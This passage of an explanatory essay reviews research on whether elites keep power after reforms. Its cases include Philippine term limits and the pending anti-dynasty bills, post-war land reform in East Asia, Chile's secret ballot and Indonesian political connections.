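Land reform can reduce productivity even when it does transfer land. *Land Reform and Productivity* (Adamopoulos and Restuccia 2020) models Philippine agriculture using pre-reform farm data. In the model, the reform immediately reduces average farm size by 34 per cent and agricultural productivity by 17 per cent. The ceiling on landholdings stops the most capable farmers from running larger farms, and it changes who chooses to farm and which technology they use. The losses depend heavily on the fact that officials decided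 who got the land and recipients could not transfer it. If a market had allocated the land above the ceiling, both effects would have been about a third as large, with farm size falling by roughly 11 per cent and productivity by 6 per cent.

These figures are model estimates, not measurements of farms before and after 1988. The model is also about output, and a smaller harvest might be worth accepting if it freed tenants from a landlord. Still, the result makes the ban on transfers harder to defend on its own. A ban can keep old owners from buying the land back, as the Colombian evidence suggests they might. But the Luisita case suggests that recipients without capital lease their land out anyway, in which case the ban reduces output without giving much protection.

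### Term limits and the relatives who take over

The 1987 constitution limited members of the House of Representatives, governors and local officials to three consecutive three-year terms. Between 1946 and 1972 they had served four-year terms, with no limit on how many. After three terms, a politician could immediately run for a different office, or sit out one term and run for the old one again.

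Political families adapted quickly to term limits. *Political Reform and Elite Persistence* (Querubin 2013) describes how Antonio Cuenco, a congressman from Cebu City, had to leave office in 1998. His wife Nancy won the seat, and he took it back three years later. In Camiguin province, Pedro Romualdo left Congress in 1998 to become governor, and his son Jurdin took his seat. When both reached their limits in 2007, they exchanged offices.

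The Marcoses did much the same in Ilocos Norte. Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the dictator's son, was governor from 1998 and his sister Imee was in Congress. In 2007 he took her seat and a cousin became governor. In 2010 their mother Imelda won the seat with over 80 per cent of the vote, and Marcos Jr., who is now president, moved to the Senate.

Querubin collected the names of nearly 7,000 candidates for Congress and governorships from 1946 to 2007. He identified relatives by matching surnames within each province, including mothers' and husbands' names. Matching surnames works better in the Philippines than in most countries because a governor in 1849 assigned different surnames to different towns. Of the 218 members of Congress who won a third term between 1995 and 2004, relatives replaced 87, or 40 per cent, at the next election. Querubin's total is 31 per cent, but it includes members elected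 in 2007, whose successors he could not yet observe. Governors more often changed office, and 29 of 73 moved directly to Congress or the Senate.

Some of these families would have lost their seats anyway, so Querubin used difference-in-differences, comparing politicians in their third term with those in their second, before and after the reform. The table shows his estimates of how much the limits changed the chance of still being in office, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. "Any of three offices" means Congress, the Senate or a governorship.

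| Who is still in office | Members of Congress | Governors |
|---|---|---|
| The politician, same office, next term | −56 (9) | −64 (19) |
| The politician, any of three offices, next term | −47 (9) | −23 (20) |
| The politician or a relative, same office, next term | −25 (9) | −36 (21) |
| The politician or a relative, any of three offices, next term | −15 (9) | −5 (20) |
| The politician or a relative, any of three offices, at any later time | +1 (6) | −5 (9) |

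Term limits clearly removed individuals from office, but most of the effect disappears once relatives and other offices are counted. Querubin concludes that the limits had no statistically significant effect on whether families stayed in power. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for members of Congress in the next term, where the margin of error runs from a fall of about 33 percentage points to a rise of 3. When he instead treated second-termers before 1972 as equivalent to third-termers later, because both had served about as long, he estimated a statistically significant fall of 34 points. He treats that estimate cautiously because it brings first-termers into the comparison.

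The long-run estimate in the last row of the table is better evidence. It is close to zero, and its margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 12 points for members of Congress. The method also tends to exaggerate the effect of the limits, because the reform seems to have made second-termers safer by giving strong challengers a reason to wait for an open seat. After 1987, incumbents running for re-election to Congress won by an average of 37 points, up from 16 before, and 63 congressional races had only one candidate, which never happened between 1946 and 1972. Querubin acknowledges that television and new discretionary funds for members of Congress could also have helped incumbents.

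He also reports that the average number of terms served increased after the reform, from 1.7 to 1.9 for members of Congress. But the terms became shorter, so the average time in office fell from about 6.8 years to 5.7.

*Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation* (Labonne, Parsa and Querubin, 2020) finds that term limits greatly increased the number of women who ran for mayor and won. The whole increase came from female relatives of term-limited mayors, so counting new officeholders alone would misleadingly suggest that the reform had succeeded.

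### What winning office once is worth

*Family and Politics* (Querubin 2016) tests whether holding office helps families keep winning, beyond the advantages of being rich or well known. It compares candidates who narrowly won their first election with candidates who narrowly lost and never served. The two groups probably had similar wealth and reputations, but the narrow winners were around five times as likely to have a relative in office later.

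Members of political families tend to win slightly more than their share of very close races, so the two groups may not be perfectly alike. But the excess is a few percentage points, which seems too small to explain a fivefold difference.

Querubin argues that public office gives a politician money and favours to distribute, and that relatives benefit if they first run while the politician is still in office. De jure power thus produces de facto power, which the family keeps when the legal term ends. This helps explain why the term limits did so little. When a politician reached the limit, his wife or son could run in the same election, using the resources of his office. It also implies that a rule against immediate succession by relatives would weaken the families more than a shorter term would.

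### A ban that Congress has to write

The 1987 constitution also instructs the state to prohibit political dynasties "as may be defined by law". Its drafters could not agree on which relatives and offices to cover, so they left the definition to Congress, which never supplied one. On 26 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this failure was a grave abuse of discretion, according to SunStar's *The quest for anti-political dynasty law* (2026). The Court refused to let the election commission enforce the ban by itself, because no law yet defines a dynasty. *Supreme Court presses Congress to enact anti-dynasty law* (2026) reports that the Court set no deadline and accepted that it cannot dictate what Congress writes.

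The legislators who must write the law would be among the first it affected. According to Khaleej Times' *Philippine Supreme Court to Congress* (2026), about 80 per cent of district representatives, 83 per cent of senators and 71 of the 82 provincial governors come from political families.

The House passed an anti-political dynasty bill on 3 June 2026. Its principal authors were the Speaker and the majority leader, Sandro Marcos, the president's son. Daily Tribune's *Speaker Dy hails House panel approval of anti-political dynasty bill* (2026) describes the version that a committee approved in March. That version would bar spouses and relatives up to the second degree, such as siblings or grandparents and grandchildren, from holding national office at the same time, or from serving together in the same provincial, city or village government. A bill that a Senate committee backed in February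 goes further. According to BusinessWorld's *Senate body backs 2nd degree ban on political dynasties* (2026), it would also bar relatives from holding national and local offices at the same time, and from directly succeeding an incumbent.

Applied to the families in Querubin's study, the two versions would work roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | House version | Senate committee version |
|---|---|---|
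| Nancy Cuenco takes her husband's seat for one term | Allowed | Barred |
| Pedro Romualdo is governor while his son is in Congress | Apparently allowed | Barred |
| Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s cousin succeeds him as governor | Allowed | Allowed |

Neither bill covers first cousins, who are relatives in the fourth degree. The House version would also still let relatives succeed each other at the end of a term, which is when Querubin's evidence suggests that office helps them most. Orcullo (2026), in *Sandro*, reports that Marcos defended it as the version that could get enough votes, not necessarily the best one. He is probably right about the votes in a chamber full of dynasties, which is also why the legislation they pass is unlikely to weaken them much.

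Forty-one business and civil society groups want a ban on political dynasties that covers relatives up to the fourth degree and makes them wait one election before succeeding each other. A separate campaign is trying to bypass Congress through a people's initiative, in which citizens propose a law by petition and then vote on it. According to Khaleej Times' *Philippines launches digital campaign to break political dynasties* (2026), the campaign needs signatures from about 7.5 million people, a tenth of registered voters, including at least 3 per cent in each district. Even its draft would let a family hold one national and one local office in the same province, according to SunStar's *110K signatures sought for anti-dynasty campaign in Davao City* (2026).

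At the end of November 2026, the Senate bill was still in the committee on electoral reforms, according to Daily Tribune's *Akbayan rekindles call for ‘genuine’ anti-dynasty law on Bonifacio Day* (2026). The committee's chairman, Jinggoy Estrada, was in detention over a pending plunder case and belongs to one of the four families with siblings in the Senate. Candidates for the 2028 elections register from 20 to 26 September 2027, and the election commission must write detailed rules before then, so a law passed much later than mid-2027 would probably come too late for that election.

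### Whether voters simply prefer these families

Many Filipinos vote for these families freely, and a ban would take that choice away. Querubin accepts that such votes can be rational. Philippine parties are weak, so a family name may be the best available guide to what a candidate will do, and a well-connected relative may bring more money to the district. *The Staying Power of Dynastic Politicians in the Philippines*, in the Kyoto Review of Southeast Asia, reports that candidates with central places in local family networks also do better in elections.

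Relatives of narrow winners did better in later elections than relatives of narrow losers, even though the two groups of families had almost equal support at the start. Initial popularity therefore cannot fully explain the winning families' later success. The comparison does not rule out that these families earned their later support by governing well.

Acuna, Alejandro and Leung (2025) point out in *The Families that Stay Together* that evidence on how well political dynasties govern is limited. In *An Empirical Analysis of Political Dynasties in the 15th Philippine Congress*, Mendoza, Beja and colleagues found lower living standards in districts with dynastic representatives, who were also richer than other members and won by larger margins. The lower living standards could mean that dynasties govern badly or that poor voters depend more on patrons, a problem Mendoza (2023) compares to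 the chicken and the egg.

In *When running for office runs in the family*, Dulay and Go use close mayoral elections to study mayors whose relatives hold other offices at the same time. They argue that these mayors can change policy more easily because a relative has replaced a possible opponent, but that this need not bring more economic development. A mayor with no opponents can build a clinic faster, but the council has little reason to check what it cost.

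Voters also cannot easily tell a service from a favour. Querubin notes that Philippine politicians advertise public works as if they had paid for them personally. If a family controls the clinic, the road budget and the jobs at the town hall, a vote for it may reflect gratitude, fear of losing those things or a sound judgement of its record, and the ballot does not show which. Open races would provide better evidence of what voters want, but after 1987 the strongest challengers usually waited for the incumbent to leave before running, and a relative of the incumbent was often ready to run then too.

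## When revolutions and imposed reforms displaced old elites

The Philippine reforms left the leading families in Congress, where they could decide how far the laws would go. Foreign armies and revolutionary governments have sometimes removed an old elite without needing its consent. These cases are a check on the rest of the evidence, which may overstate how often elites survive because researchers have more reason to study an elite that survived a reform than one that disappeared. Suppose old elites outlast 40 of 100 reforms, and researchers write about 36 of those 40 but only 12 of the other 60. Elites would then survive in 75 per cent of the 48 studies, although the true rate is 40 per cent.

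Studies that link the distant past to the present have a related weakness. Jerven and Suesse (2025), in *On the persistence of persistence*, discuss the charge that such work on Africa involves a "compression of history". Because they lack annual data, researchers trace today's poverty to old institutional choices without checking whether the link held in the decades between. Jerven and Suesse use tax revenues from 1900 to 2015 to fill the gap. An elite can also fall and later return, and comparing only the first and last dates would miss this.

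Studying harsher reforms only partly corrects the selection bias. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are famous cases of land reform partly because their economies grew so fast afterwards.

### French rule in Germany

From 1792 French armies occupied much of western Germany. France ruled the Rhineland directly, and Napoleon later put relatives in charge of new states to the east of it. The French abolished serfdom and the guilds, which controlled entry to most urban trades, and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) dates these reforms in 19 German territories. The last column of the table gives the average time that four reforms had been in force by 1850, counting the two shown plus the civil code and new rules on land tenure.

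| Territory | French rule | Government after 1815 | Serfdom abolished | Guilds abolished | Average years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland | 19 years | Prussia | 1798 | 1795 | 50 |
| Westphalia | 6 years | Prussia | 1808 | 1809 | 28 |
| Hesse-Kassel | 6 years | Old dynasty | 1808–14, again in 1832 | 1808–16, again in 1869 | 15 |
| Baden | None | Own dynasty | 1783 | 1862 | 34 |

Westphalia and Hesse-Kassel both had six years of French rule. Prussia, which had begun its own reforms after France defeated it in 1806, kept serfdom and the guilds abolished in Westphalia but did not keep the civil code. The dynasty that returned to Hesse-Kassel restored serfdom and the guilds. In the Rhineland, a new elite that owed its position to the French reforms successfully defended the French codes. So who governed afterwards seems to have mattered at least as much as how long the French stayed.

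Acemoglu and Cantoni suggest that the French reforms worked because they changed so many things at once that a return to the old order became largely impossible. They admit they have no direct evidence for this explanation, and their own dates for Hesse-Kassel fit it poorly.

The economic effects of French rule are also uncertain. West of the river Elbe, 44 per cent of people in formerly occupied territories lived in towns in 1900, compared with 36 per cent elsewhere, but a gap of 3 points already existed in 1800. One estimate is that 19 years of French rule raised the urban share by about 12 points by 1900, with a margin of error running from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 27.

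Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argue that Acemoglu and Cantoni misdated the reforms and that their model has no explanatory power once the dates are corrected. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, reanalysed figures for 447 Prussian counties. Of the 238 that the French had controlled, 204 were in the west, which was richer before the French arrived. After allowing for such regional differences, he detected no effect of French rule on the later economy. He agrees that rulers in the Hesse region restored the guilds after 1815, but thinks the guilds lasted only another 20 to 30 years.

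Edwards also points out that the power of Rhineland landlords had declined by the sixteenth century, and that when the French arrived, peasants there already paid rent in cash and had nearly full rights to their farms. The strongest landlords lived in eastern Prussia, where few counties came under French control. The Rhineland is therefore weak evidence that an imposed reform can defeat a powerful landed elite.

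### Land reform in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

The landlords of East Asia were much stronger when governments moved against them after 1945. In Japan, the American occupation authorities pressed the government to buy nearly all the land of absentee landlords, and most of what resident landlords rented out, and to sell it cheaply to the tenants. The share of land farmed by tenants fell from almost half to about a tenth, and inflation wiped out most of the landlords' compensation. The occupation also gave women the vote, legalized trade unions and broke up the largest business groups, so the effects of land reform can't be separated from those of the other reforms.

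In Taiwan, the reformers were Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had lost mainland China to the Communists in 1949. Most of them came from the mainland and had few ties to Taiwan's landowners, as WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Land Reform in Taiwan* points out. They could also pay the landowners with businesses seized from the Japanese, who had ruled the island until 1945, and they had a great deal of American aid. According to King's *Taiwan*, supporters saw the reform as a weapon against communist infiltration.

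Taiwan's government first cut rents, then sold public land that had belonged to the Japanese, and finally broke up larger private estates. In Latin America, landlords could often win over the local officials who applied a reform. According to Taiwan Today, a government magazine, Taiwan tried to prevent this by giving tenants a greater voice than landlords on the township committees that settled rent disputes, and by sending government teams to inspect rent payments.

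South Korea's government began redistributing land in 1950, four years after communist North Korea had confiscated its landlords' estates. Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950* finds that the reform reached only about 70 per cent of its goal, mainly because of loopholes in the law, and the Korean War interrupted the work almost at once. Even so, the reform ended the old system of absentee landlords. The war probably helped end it, because wartime inflation destroyed the value of the landlords' bonds, as inflation had in Japan.

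Economists long credited land reform with much of Taiwan's later growth. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, estimated the effects of the sale of public land and the break-up of private estates separately:

| | Sale of formerly Japanese public land | Break-up of larger private estates |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy | Fell | Fell |
| Farm productivity | Rice yields rose | No increase |
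| Workers | Larger share in farming | Women moved from farming into manufacturing |

The sale of public land probably raised yields because farmers became freer to choose their crops, but it explains at most a sixth of the growth in rice yields in the 1950s. The break-up of estates may have created farms too small to be viable. *Land Reform and Structural Transformation*, a thesis on all three countries, is more favourable to land reform, finding that it had lasting positive effects on the move out of farming, reduced inequality of assets and gave farmers a reason to invest in land they now owned. Kim and Wang's result is probably the better guide to Taiwan because it separates two policies with different effects.

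Kim and Lee (2025) study the same incentive in South Korea. Suppose an extra week of weeding yields rice worth 10 and takes effort the farmer values at 6. An owner would do the work and gain 4, but a sharecropper who hands over half the crop would get only 5 and so would not do it. Economists call the resulting loss Marshallian inefficiency. Kim and Lee examine how much the transfer of ownership reduced this loss and how the reform affected later generations' education.

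Most of these results concern output, not power. The part of Taiwan's reform that did most to displace landlords, the break-up of private estates, left productivity unchanged. Many landlords seem to have kept their wealth in another form. Taiwan Today reported that most had become merchants and industrialists, and quoted one who had sold 30 hectares and now made more from textiles than he had from land. It also reported that 35,413 farmers had been elected to office in about a decade. Taiwan Today is a government magazine and had reason to make the reform look painless, but its account is plausible given how the landlords were paid. Much of the power the landlords lost went to the Nationalists, who kept Taiwan under martial law until 1987. Peru's military government likewise replaced the landlords with the state.

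### The grandchildren of China's old elite

The Communists on the mainland took the landlords' estates without paying for them and killed many of the owners. They gave each family a class label, and those labelled landlords or rich peasants faced discrimination for decades. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, the government also closed many schools and universities. *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror, David Yang, Yang You and Weihong Zeng, compares descendants of the old elite with other people, using archival records and modern household surveys. NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* summarizes the paper.

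The children of the old elite earned 18 per cent less than their peers and had less schooling. Their own children, however, earned roughly 16 per cent more than people whose grandparents had not belonged to the elite, and stayed in school longer. A researcher who compared only the grandparents with the grandchildren would miss the middle generation's decline.

The middle generation was poorer and less educated than its peers, so inherited money and formal schooling are poor explanations for the recovery. Alesina and colleagues point to what families could still pass on at home, including skills and the value they placed on education and hard work. They also find that networks of relatives survived the revolutions. Family connections probably also helped the sons of American slaveholders.

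The evidence on values is weaker than the evidence on income, because people who have done well may come to believe in hard work as a result of their success. The comparison also leaves out families who fled abroad, and those who stayed and survived may have been unusually adaptable. The income advantage returned among the old elite's grandchildren, but the old officeholders and policies did not. The Communist Party still governs, and farmers still cannot own land privately.

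Similar channels seem to have operated after an earlier Chinese upheaval, the fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644. Shiue and Keller (2025), in *People versus Places*, found that the elite families they studied persisted, while the regions that suffered the most destruction did lastingly worse. Learning is harder to destroy or confiscate than property, and families with more exposure to the destruction turned towards careers in the civil service, which required passing examinations, and handed down this emphasis on examinations more strongly.

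### Mayors who stayed on in Indonesia

Indonesia's old elite kept public office, which China's had lost. General Soeharto fell unexpectedly in May 1998 after more than three decades in power, but the district mayors his regime had appointed could finish their five-year terms. A mayor appointed in 1994 had only about a year left, while one appointed in 1997 could stay until 2002. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture*, Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann (2017) used this accident of timing to measure how much extra time in office benefited the old regime. Their main comparisons covered up to 129 districts, and they measured every outcome after the last of these mayors had left.

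| Outcome | Average | Effect of each later year of appointment |
|---|---|---|
| New mayor or deputy had ties to the old regime, 2005–08 | 71% | +10.9 points (4.4) |
| Soeharto's party, Golkar, backed the new mayor, 2005–08 | 21% | +13.1 points (4.8) |
| Golkar's share of the vote, 2009 | 15.2% | +1.4 points (0.7) |
| Firms that paid illegal fees to soldiers or police | 14% | +2.4 points (0.9) |
| Number of candidates for mayor | 3.9 | −0.28 (0.14) |

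Districts with later appointments also had fewer schools and health services for their population. The date of appointment was unrelated to earlier support for Golkar or to the districts' other characteristics, so it is unlikely that districts with later appointments were more loyal to Soeharto. These districts received no less money from the central government, so punishment by the new rulers does not explain their poorer services.

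Only about 12 per cent of the Soeharto mayors won re-election, so power stayed with the same kind of people rather than the same individuals. "Ties to the old regime" is a broad category that covers anyone who had been a soldier, bureaucrat or politician before 1998, even an official who privately disliked the regime. The results for Golkar's vote and for extortion don't depend on this definition.

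Martinez-Bravo and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model in which each extra unit of influence bought in the same period costs more than the last. Suppose that buying 1, 2 or 3 units in a year costs a mayor 1, 4 or 9, and that a total of T units is worth 12T − T² to him. With one year left he buys 3 units for 9, but with two years left he buys 2 units a year and ends up with 4 units for 8. Such purchases could be a network of brokers to buy votes or a deal with the local garrison, both of which take time to arrange. Garrisons supported the old elite at elections and in return could extort money from firms.

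### Which cases fit the model

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a reform is more likely to last if it gives citizens a very large advantage, or if it reduces what the elite gains from power (R) or how much influence its money buys (φ). Japan fits the model best because tenants became owners, which left landlords little to gain from cheap rural labour, while new voters and legal unions strengthened the citizens' side. Indonesia's failed reform also fits, because citizens gained the vote but the mayors kept their budgets and their friends in the army.

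Taiwan and South Korea fit the model only partly. Landlords there lost their reason to fight for control of the countryside, as the model requires, but neither country became a stable democracy for decades. The model also does not include a government strong enough to take landlords' land without depending on voters. Landlords in the model spend money on politics only when they can gain from it, which suggests why paying Taiwan's landlords with factories did not undo the reform. The model does not show whether, as factory owners, Taiwan's former landlords gained as much from the Nationalists' restrictions on strikes as they had gained as landlords.

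Hesse-Kassel is a harder case for the model. The French changed its laws on land, labour, trade and legal status together, but the old dynasty undid much of this within a few years. Changing several institutions at once is therefore not enough if those who lost by it regain control of the government before anyone else is strong enough to resist. Southern counties that lost their garrisons after Reconstruction had a similar problem.

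China's results neither confirm nor contradict the model, which predicts who controls policy, not how families fare. They do show that people whose land is confiscated can keep advantages that do not appear in land registers. Alesina and colleagues measured income and schooling, so finding out whether the grandchildren's recovery has also brought them political influence would require other data, such as the family backgrounds of local officials.

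## How to detect de facto power when the formal rules stay the same

Most of the evidence so far comes from reforms, because researchers can compare outcomes before and after a change in the law. But an elite can also hold de facto power for decades under unchanged rules. Suppose a town council decides five disputed questions in a year, and the largest landowner gets his way on four of them. He may have used his power, or the councillors may simply agree with him, perhaps because they own land too. He may also have been lucky. If a coin toss decided each question, he would win at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time.

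Counting officeholders from old families, as researchers did for the Texas legislature, cannot settle whether an elite has de facto power, because a landowner with such power doesn't need a seat. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts that an elite spends more on influence in a democracy, but much of that spending is secret. Researchers therefore look for cases where power and shared opinions would lead to different results.

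### Issues that never reach a vote

In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists such as Robert Dahl studied power by recording who prevailed in disputed decisions. Anyone can check such a record, but SLCC Pressbooks notes in an open textbook that it draws attention to the obvious and away from subtler kinds of power. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this criticism in "Two Faces of Power" (1962), arguing that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up for decision. They later called this nondecision-making.

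A landowner may be so powerful that no councillor has ever proposed a higher land tax, because they all expect him to ruin anyone who does. The council's minutes would not record this, and he might lose half of the votes he cares about, so he could appear to have no more power than an ordinary citizen.

A higher land tax may be missing from a town's agenda because nobody there wants one. In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam objects that Bachrach and Baratz confuse covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community does things, and that their approach does not help empirical research. The objection is fair, since a researcher who treats every missing issue as evidence of power will find power even where nobody has used it.

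One solution is to compare places that have the same problem. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson studied two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Both cities had dirty air, so Gary's delay is hard to explain by a lack of pollution. But two cities can differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

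### When landlords could no longer see the ballot

A secret ballot should change how farm workers vote if they have been supporting their landlord's party because he might evict them, but not if they agree with the party. Baland and Robinson tested this in *Land and Power* (2006; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008), using Chile's introduction of an effective secret ballot on 31 May 1958.

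Chile formally ended open voting in 1925, but each party still printed its own ballots, and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted. Landlords often gave their workers ballots for the party the landlord favored and drove them to the polls. A 1958 law replaced the party ballots with a single official ballot that listed every party.

Baland and Robinson also explain why landlords could control votes so cheaply. Many estates employed *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the land and were better off than migrant labourers. Suppose an inquilino's job is worth 120 to him and he could earn 100 elsewhere. He values voting for his own party at 8, and another party would pay him 5 for his vote. Disobeying the landlord would gain him at most 13, but losing his job would cost him 20, so he obeys. The landlord pays nothing extra for the vote because he already offers a good job to make the man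 work hard. He can trade the vote to a party for money or favours.

Baland and Robinson collected election results for 246 municipalities and grouped them by the ratio of inquilinos to registered voters. For each group, the table shows the average vote share of the right-wing parties, which large landowners traditionally supported.

| Communas | 1957 | 1965 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos than the median | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 points |
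| More inquilinos than the median | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 points |
| Gap | 17.0 points | 2.9 points | −14.1 points |

This is a difference-in-differences comparison. The right lost votes everywhere, but it lost 14.1 points more where landlords had more workers to control. In Baland and Robinson's main equation, which controls for each communa's lasting traits, the link between inquilinos and right-wing votes was strong in 1957 and had vanished by 1965. Their conclusion that the difference between localities completely disappeared is slightly too strong, because about a quarter of the 1957 relationship remained in their simple comparison across communas.

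A larger problem is that the electorate grew quickly, from an average of 2,876 votes cast per communa in 1957 to 7,248 in 1965. Suppose two communas each have 1,000 voters, with 300 inquilinos in one and 100 in the other. All the inquilinos vote for the right on their landlords' orders, and 30 per cent of the other voters choose it freely. The right gets 51 per cent in the first communa and 37 per cent in the second. If both electorates then grow to 2,500 without any new inquilinos, the figures fall to 38.4 and 32.8 per cent. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 5.6, although the landlords control as many votes as before.

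Baland and Robinson knew this and tried several assumptions about who had registered. When they assumed, as in this example, that the number of inquilinos who voted stayed constant, the estimated fall in landlords' influence was small and indistinguishable from zero. They consider that assumption unsatisfactory and prefer two others. Under one, inquilinos registered at the same rate as everyone else, and the fall was large and clear. Under the other, a fixed proportion of inquilinos voted, and the fall was clear in the basic version but not after they allowed for different trends in each province. So the result depends partly on how many inquilinos voted each year, which nobody recorded.

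Other things also changed between the two elections. Gamboa Valenzuela (2011), in *Reformando reglas electorales*, counts five electoral reforms in 1958 and 1962, which introduced the single ballot and restricted, then abolished, pacts between parties. The Communist Party became legal again in 1958. According to González, a small land reform began in 1962 and became more radical under President Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat, after 1964. Farm workers might have turned to Frei's party in the hope of getting land, whether or not their landlord could see their ballot. The right's average vote had fallen only from 40.7 to 35.2 per cent by 1961, and most of its decline came in the next four years.

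### What the votes were worth to landowners

Land prices help with the problem of timing, because buyers can respond to a reform long before the next election. If an estate brought its owner votes as well as crops, it should have lost value when he lost control of the votes. For *The Political Value of Land* (2011), Baland and Robinson collected the asking prices of 1,117 farms advertised in the newspaper *El Mercurio* between August 1956 and December 1960, before the land reform began.

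The average inflation-adjusted price per hectare fell by 36 per cent after the reform, from 171,000 to 109,000 pesos. It fell most in provinces where inquilinos made up more of the farm workforce. Baland and Robinson estimate that control of votes had accounted for about a quarter of the land's value. Bellemare, in *Land and Politics*, quotes a similar figure from the published version, a fall of about 26 per cent where patron-client relationships were predominant. Naidu found the reverse in the American South, where farmland became more valuable after Black voters lost the vote.

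To check whether votes could plausibly account for a quarter of a large estate's value, Baland and Robinson took the prices Chilean parties paid for votes in the cities around 1915, converted them to 1957 money, and calculated what a lifetime of votes would have been worth to the estate. The inquilinos' own votes were worth 3.7 to 13.2 per cent of its value, and the votes of all its workers were worth 10 to 41 per cent. A quarter is possible, but only if landlords controlled many votes besides those of the inquilinos or gained other favours from politicians.

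Landowners might also have cut their prices because they feared expropriation. Baland and Robinson reply that the Chilean stock market did not fall after the conservative Jorge Alessandri won the presidency in 1958, and that few people expected a serious land reform until the mid-1960s. This is reasonable, but Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in January 1959, in the middle of the period they study, which may have worried some owners of large estates.

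The two tests have different weaknesses. Growth in the electorate could distort the election results but not farm prices, and fear of land reform is a much weaker explanation for prices in 1960 than for votes in 1965. Together, the tests make a good case that Chilean landlords controlled votes, though the extent is uncertain. A secret ballot protects only the vote itself. Baland and Robinson point out that employers can still dismiss people for actions they can see, such as joining a union or a demonstration.

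Researchers can apply the same logic to enforcement, as Chacón and Jensen did with army garrisons in the Reconstruction South. But governments rarely change secrecy or enforcement alone, so the method works only in a few times and places.

### Rulers with few rivals

When there is no sudden change to study, researchers can compare places where the rules are the same but powerful people face different amounts of competition. *Chiefs* (Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson, 2013) does this for Sierra Leone, where the British made paramount chiefs responsible for local government in 1896. Local notables elect each chief for life, and only members of families that the colonial authorities recognized can stand. Some chiefdoms have one ruling family and others have as many as twelve. A chief from the only ruling family has little reason to fear that his relatives will lose the office if he governs badly.

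No official list of the families exists, so the researchers interviewed elders in all 149 chiefdoms about who had ruled and when. Chiefdoms with more ruling families had higher literacy and more employment outside farming, though almost everyone farmed. An increase from 1.8 families, the average in the bottom quarter of chiefdoms, to 7.7, the average in the top quarter, was associated with about 7 percentage points more literacy and 2.3 points more non-farm employment. The gains came mostly from adding families where there were few. Chiefs with fewer rivals also had more say over who could farm or sell land, particularly when that person came from elsewhere.

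These differences could have another cause, such as early prosperity that attracted more leading families. The researchers found no link between the number of families and colonial tax assessments around 1900, but they could match only 87 chiefdoms to those records. Chiefdoms with more families were also slightly closer to the railway and the main towns, though allowing for geography reduced the literacy effect by only about a point. A larger concern is that simple averages for the top and bottom quarters differ by only 2 points, 33 per cent against 31. The estimate of 7 points comes from comparing chiefdoms within the same district and adjusting for other traits. That is probably the better comparison, but it makes the result depend more on the adjustments.

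The number of families is also only an indirect measure of power. It explains between a fifth and a third of the variation in how much a few families monopolized the chief's office, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the concentration of de facto power itself.

A researcher could easily reach the opposite conclusion by asking people what they think. In the surveys by Acemoglu and colleagues, villagers in places with fewer ruling families showed more respect for authority, went to more community meetings and did more unpaid work on the roads. One chief told the researchers that people in his chiefdom voted whichever way he told them to. The researchers think villagers who depend on a chief for land invest in their relationship with him and so want his position to last. Villagers may also simply like a strong chief. Schooling and health are poorer in such places,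 which makes the first explanation more likely but does not rule out the second.

In Indian villages, the equivalent question is whether one group owns most of the land. *Clientelism in Indian Villages* (Anderson, Francois and Kotwal, 2015), the research behind Acemoglu's example of Maratha landowners in Maharashtra, argues from a survey designed for the purpose that the landowners trade favours for votes. As in Sierra Leone, villagers report more community participation and more favourable views of the elite where the elite is stronger.

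Villages with powerful landowners may be badly governed for other reasons, and people seldom admit to selling their vote, so additional evidence is useful. India reserves some village offices for members of disadvantaged groups. Anderson and Francois found that villages in Maharashtra were governed much better under these reservations, as their theory of village politics predicted. If voters had already been getting the government they wanted, changing who could stand should not have helped so much. In *Land Inequality in India*, Malik (2026) finds from data on 270,000 villages that public services first increase with land inequality, then decline in villages that a single landlord dominates. That fits the results from Sierra Leone, where having a few rivals accounted for most of the difference.

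### What investors pay for connections

Share prices can show how much political connections are worth, because shareholders have money at stake and often know which companies have friends in government. Raymond Fisman used them in *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), a study of Indonesia under General Soeharto. Between 1995 and 1997, rumours about Soeharto's health reached the Jakarta stock exchange six times. A consulting firm had rated business groups from one to five by how much they depended on him. Fisman compared the share prices of 79 companies during these episodes and found that better-connected companies lost more value. He estimated that connections accounted for roughly a quarter of the value of the best-connected firms.

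Suppose a rumour that Soeharto might lose power makes the share prices of unconnected firms fall by 2 per cent and those of connected firms fall by 7 per cent, although no law has changed. The difference of 5 points is what investors think the connection might be worth, multiplied by how much more likely they now think Soeharto is to lose power. Comparing the two groups removes most of the effect of a general fear of instability, because instability hurts unconnected firms too. Some of that effect remains if connected firms work in industries that suffer more from turmoil, such as construction.

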